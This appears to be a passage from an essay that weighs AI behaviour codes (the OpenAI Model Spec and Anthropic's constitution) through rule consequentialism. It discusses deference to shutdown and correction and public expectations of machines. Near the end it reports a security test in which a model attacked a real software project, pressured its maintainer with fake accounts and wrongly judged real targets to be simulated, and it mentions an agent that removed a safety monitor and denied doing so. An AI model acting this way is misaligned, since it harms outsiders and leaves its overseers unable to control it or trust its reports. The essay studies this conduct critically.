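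The October revision requires more judgement from models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organize the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following relevant professional norms, so part of the code now comes from the corresponding human role.

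Giving the model more room for judgement brings it closer to deciding for people what would be best for them, which the new Spec tries to prevent. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model undermines someone's agency when it secretly decides what they "really" want. If a user has written an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't act as if they had already decided not to send it because it predicts that regret. Under act consequentialism, an accurate prediction might well justify quietly not sending the email.

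### Deferring to oversight

An employee who thinks she is being dismissed unfairly can sue, join a union or refuse to train her replacement. Neither company allows its models anything comparable. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may object through legitimate channels and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it shouldn't deceive its overseers, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec requires GPT to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report any disagreement or sign that its training has gone wrong.

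Anthropic's main reason is that people can't yet check an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to know when its resistance would be justified, so it is too dangerous to build AI that resists correction at all, even for good ends. Suppose resistance does 10 units of good when the AI is right and 1,000 units of harm when it is wrong. It then does good on average only if the AI is right more than about 99% of the time. As with the self-declared elite, somebody also has to be able to establish that the AI is right that often, and no good test is available.

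| | Person in a similar job | Written code | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lies | Often acceptable | Claude tells none | People need to be able to trust AI |
| Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders | Sometimes a duty | Claude doesn't without authorization, for now | Doubtful judgement, high stakes, no established practice |
| Legal but harmful business | May decline or object | GPT helps without demanding a justification | Intellectual freedom |
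| Shutdown or correction | May fight dismissal by lawful means | Claude and GPT may object but not resist | Unverified motives (Anthropic), human control (OpenAI) |

The reasons based on uncertainty are temporary. If tests showed that Claude was excellent at judging fraud, and the police had a procedure for handling Claude's reports, Anthropic's case for the restriction would mostly disappear. A rule consequentialist should expect this, because a rule's expected value depends on the evidence. The reasons based on freedom and human control would remain even if the machines became much better.

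OpenAI has already dropped some rules. It used to advise models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, but removed the advice once training produced the habit without it. Still, OpenAI denies that a very capable model would need only an instruction to be helpful and safe. It argues that intelligence doesn't settle which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values, that such a short instruction would give people nothing specific to debate or correct, and that ambiguity does more harm as models gain ability and independence. This supports the view that other people's need for assurance can keep a machine's code from collapsing into "do the best act available", even when learning more rules is easy.

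### What people expect of robots

Psychologists have studied whether the public holds machines to different rules than people. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) described a runaway train in a mine with four miners aboard. A repairman or, in another version, an advanced repair robot can save them by switching the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants expected the robot, more strongly than the repairman, to sacrifice one miner to save four. They also blamed the robot more than the repairman for not switching the train.

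If this result holds generally, a machine that defaults to inaction will often disappoint people. But a result about a robot in a mine may not apply to chatbots, and the participants were judging a single imaginary act. They weren't asked what would happen if every repair robot followed the same rule and miners knew about it.

A later study, *AI in the Sky* (2019), found less difference in the rules people apply to humans and machines. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked people about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI deciding whether to launch a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child's life at risk. Among participants willing to judge the machines morally, more than 80% thought the agent should launch the strike, whichever agent it was. But they blamed humans and machines differently, apparently because they were less inclined to see a machine as part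 of a social structure, such as a military command, that could justify its decision.

That finding is awkward for a code built on a chain of command. Many people will count a superior's approval of a strike as at least a partial justification for the human pilot who carried it out. They may not accept the same justification for a model that followed its developer's instructions, even if the rule it followed was good.

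The study also found that about 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, but only 51% about the drone. Many people therefore treat some machines as fit for moral judgement, and their willingness depends partly on how the machine is described. A survey can't settle whether it makes sense to judge or blame a machine at all, which is a question for philosophers like Lu.

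People may expect a machine to behave in a certain way without wanting it to. Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) ran four studies with about 2,600 participants for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. Participants expected AI advisers to give utilitarian advice, but trusted both human and AI advisers less when they gave it. They also trusted AI advisers less than human ones. Even those who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with that adviser more often in future than with a human one.

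It would therefore be a mistake to argue that robots should sacrifice one person to save four because people expect them to. The expectation may come from films, or from a belief that machines calculate well and feel nothing. Hooker excludes inherited prejudices when he compares codes for humans, and he would have the same reason to exclude an unfounded stereotype about robots when comparing codes for them.

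Expectations still matter when comparing codes because they affect each code's consequences. If miners believe that the robot will divert trains, they will be more careful on the side track. If they believe that it won't, some will take breaks there, and the first train it diverts will kill people who thought they were safe. A developer who adopts a surprising rule has to count the harm done while people adjust, as with the adviser's flags. But this harm is weighed with the rule's other effects, so a rule that does enough good can be worth adopting even if people don't expect it.

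Publishing a code can change expectations too, though few users will read a long document. Users are more likely to learn from what the model does, so it is important that the model follows its code.

### Judging an attack harmful and carrying it out

The case for a separate code assumed that developers can instil rules in AI agents fairly easily. A test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, casts doubt on this. In a security exercise in July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

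Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. The test asked the model to break into something and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, so this rate is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave in ordinary work. But the missing safeguards make the result more informative about training, because there was less to stop the model from acting on its dispositions.

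In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, although the problems were particularly marked in this one.

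A factual mistake could explain the runs in which the model called the people simulated, much as a soldier might fire live ammunition believing it is blank. It is a less convincing explanation of the attacks in situations where the model, when asked, said that real people would be harmed. The more natural explanation there is that the model could produce the right judgement without that judgement controlling what it did.

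The three ways of formulating rule consequentialism treat this gap differently. Under a compliance version, the model's answers to questions don't matter, and the attacks are failures to comply. Under an acceptance version such as Hooker's, accepting a rule against harming outsiders includes being motivated to follow it, and correct answers are no evidence of that motivation if the attacks continue. The teaching version includes the whole result of training, which here is a model that can recite the rule, usually keeps it, and sometimes breaks it while explaining why it doesn't apply.

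The teaching version is the most useful one for a developer, who controls a model's training but can't guarantee that the model will accept the code. OpenAI's reasons why its models don't fully match the Spec fit this version well. Training may not have caught up with the latest text, may accidentally teach something contrary to it, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. In that last case, the model complies with the code without accepting it, which looks the same as acceptance during training.

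OpenAI still says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and it is testing new ways to teach the values. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the teaching material have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do when the values conflict.

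The AISI findings also affect the collapse objection, because they weaken the case for thinking that an agent that learns quickly and has no selfish motive could handle exceptions that people would abuse. A model that persuades itself that its targets are simulated is abusing an exception, much as people do when they talk themselves into breaking promises. A strong push to finish the task can apparently lead to this abuse even without selfishness.

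Suppose an agent has the rule "don't affect outsiders, unless they are simulated". Of 1,000 tasks, 900 are simulations, and using the exception gains 1 unit in each. The other 100 are real, and using the exception does 100 units of harm in each. An agent that never made a mistake would gain 900 units. If an agent mistakes more than 9 of the real tasks for simulations, the harm exceeds the gain, and the plain rule "don't affect outsiders" is better.

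The October Spec contains a rule of this plainer kind. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model must assume that any side effects are real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless somebody has clearly told it that they aren't. The model can no longer decide for itself that no real people are affected, but the people running a test can still tell it so. Writing the rule down is again only a first step, since Mythos 5 could already say that attacking real people was harmful.

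Developers therefore have to check whether a model has internalized a rule by watching what it does in many situations, including ones where breaking the rule would help it finish a task. Asking it about the rule isn't enough. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples. This is a reasonable way to find neglected rules, but so few examples will miss most of the unusual situations in which a model is most likely to generate an excuse for breaking a rule.

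Like Hooker's code for humans, a code for AI agents has to allow for failures, but these may occur within a single model that usually follows the rule. The people who run these systems need their own rules about monitoring, restricting access and stopping an agent that goes wrong. AISI drew this lesson for its own tests and now holds that the test environment has to prevent harm even if the model doesn't behave as expected.
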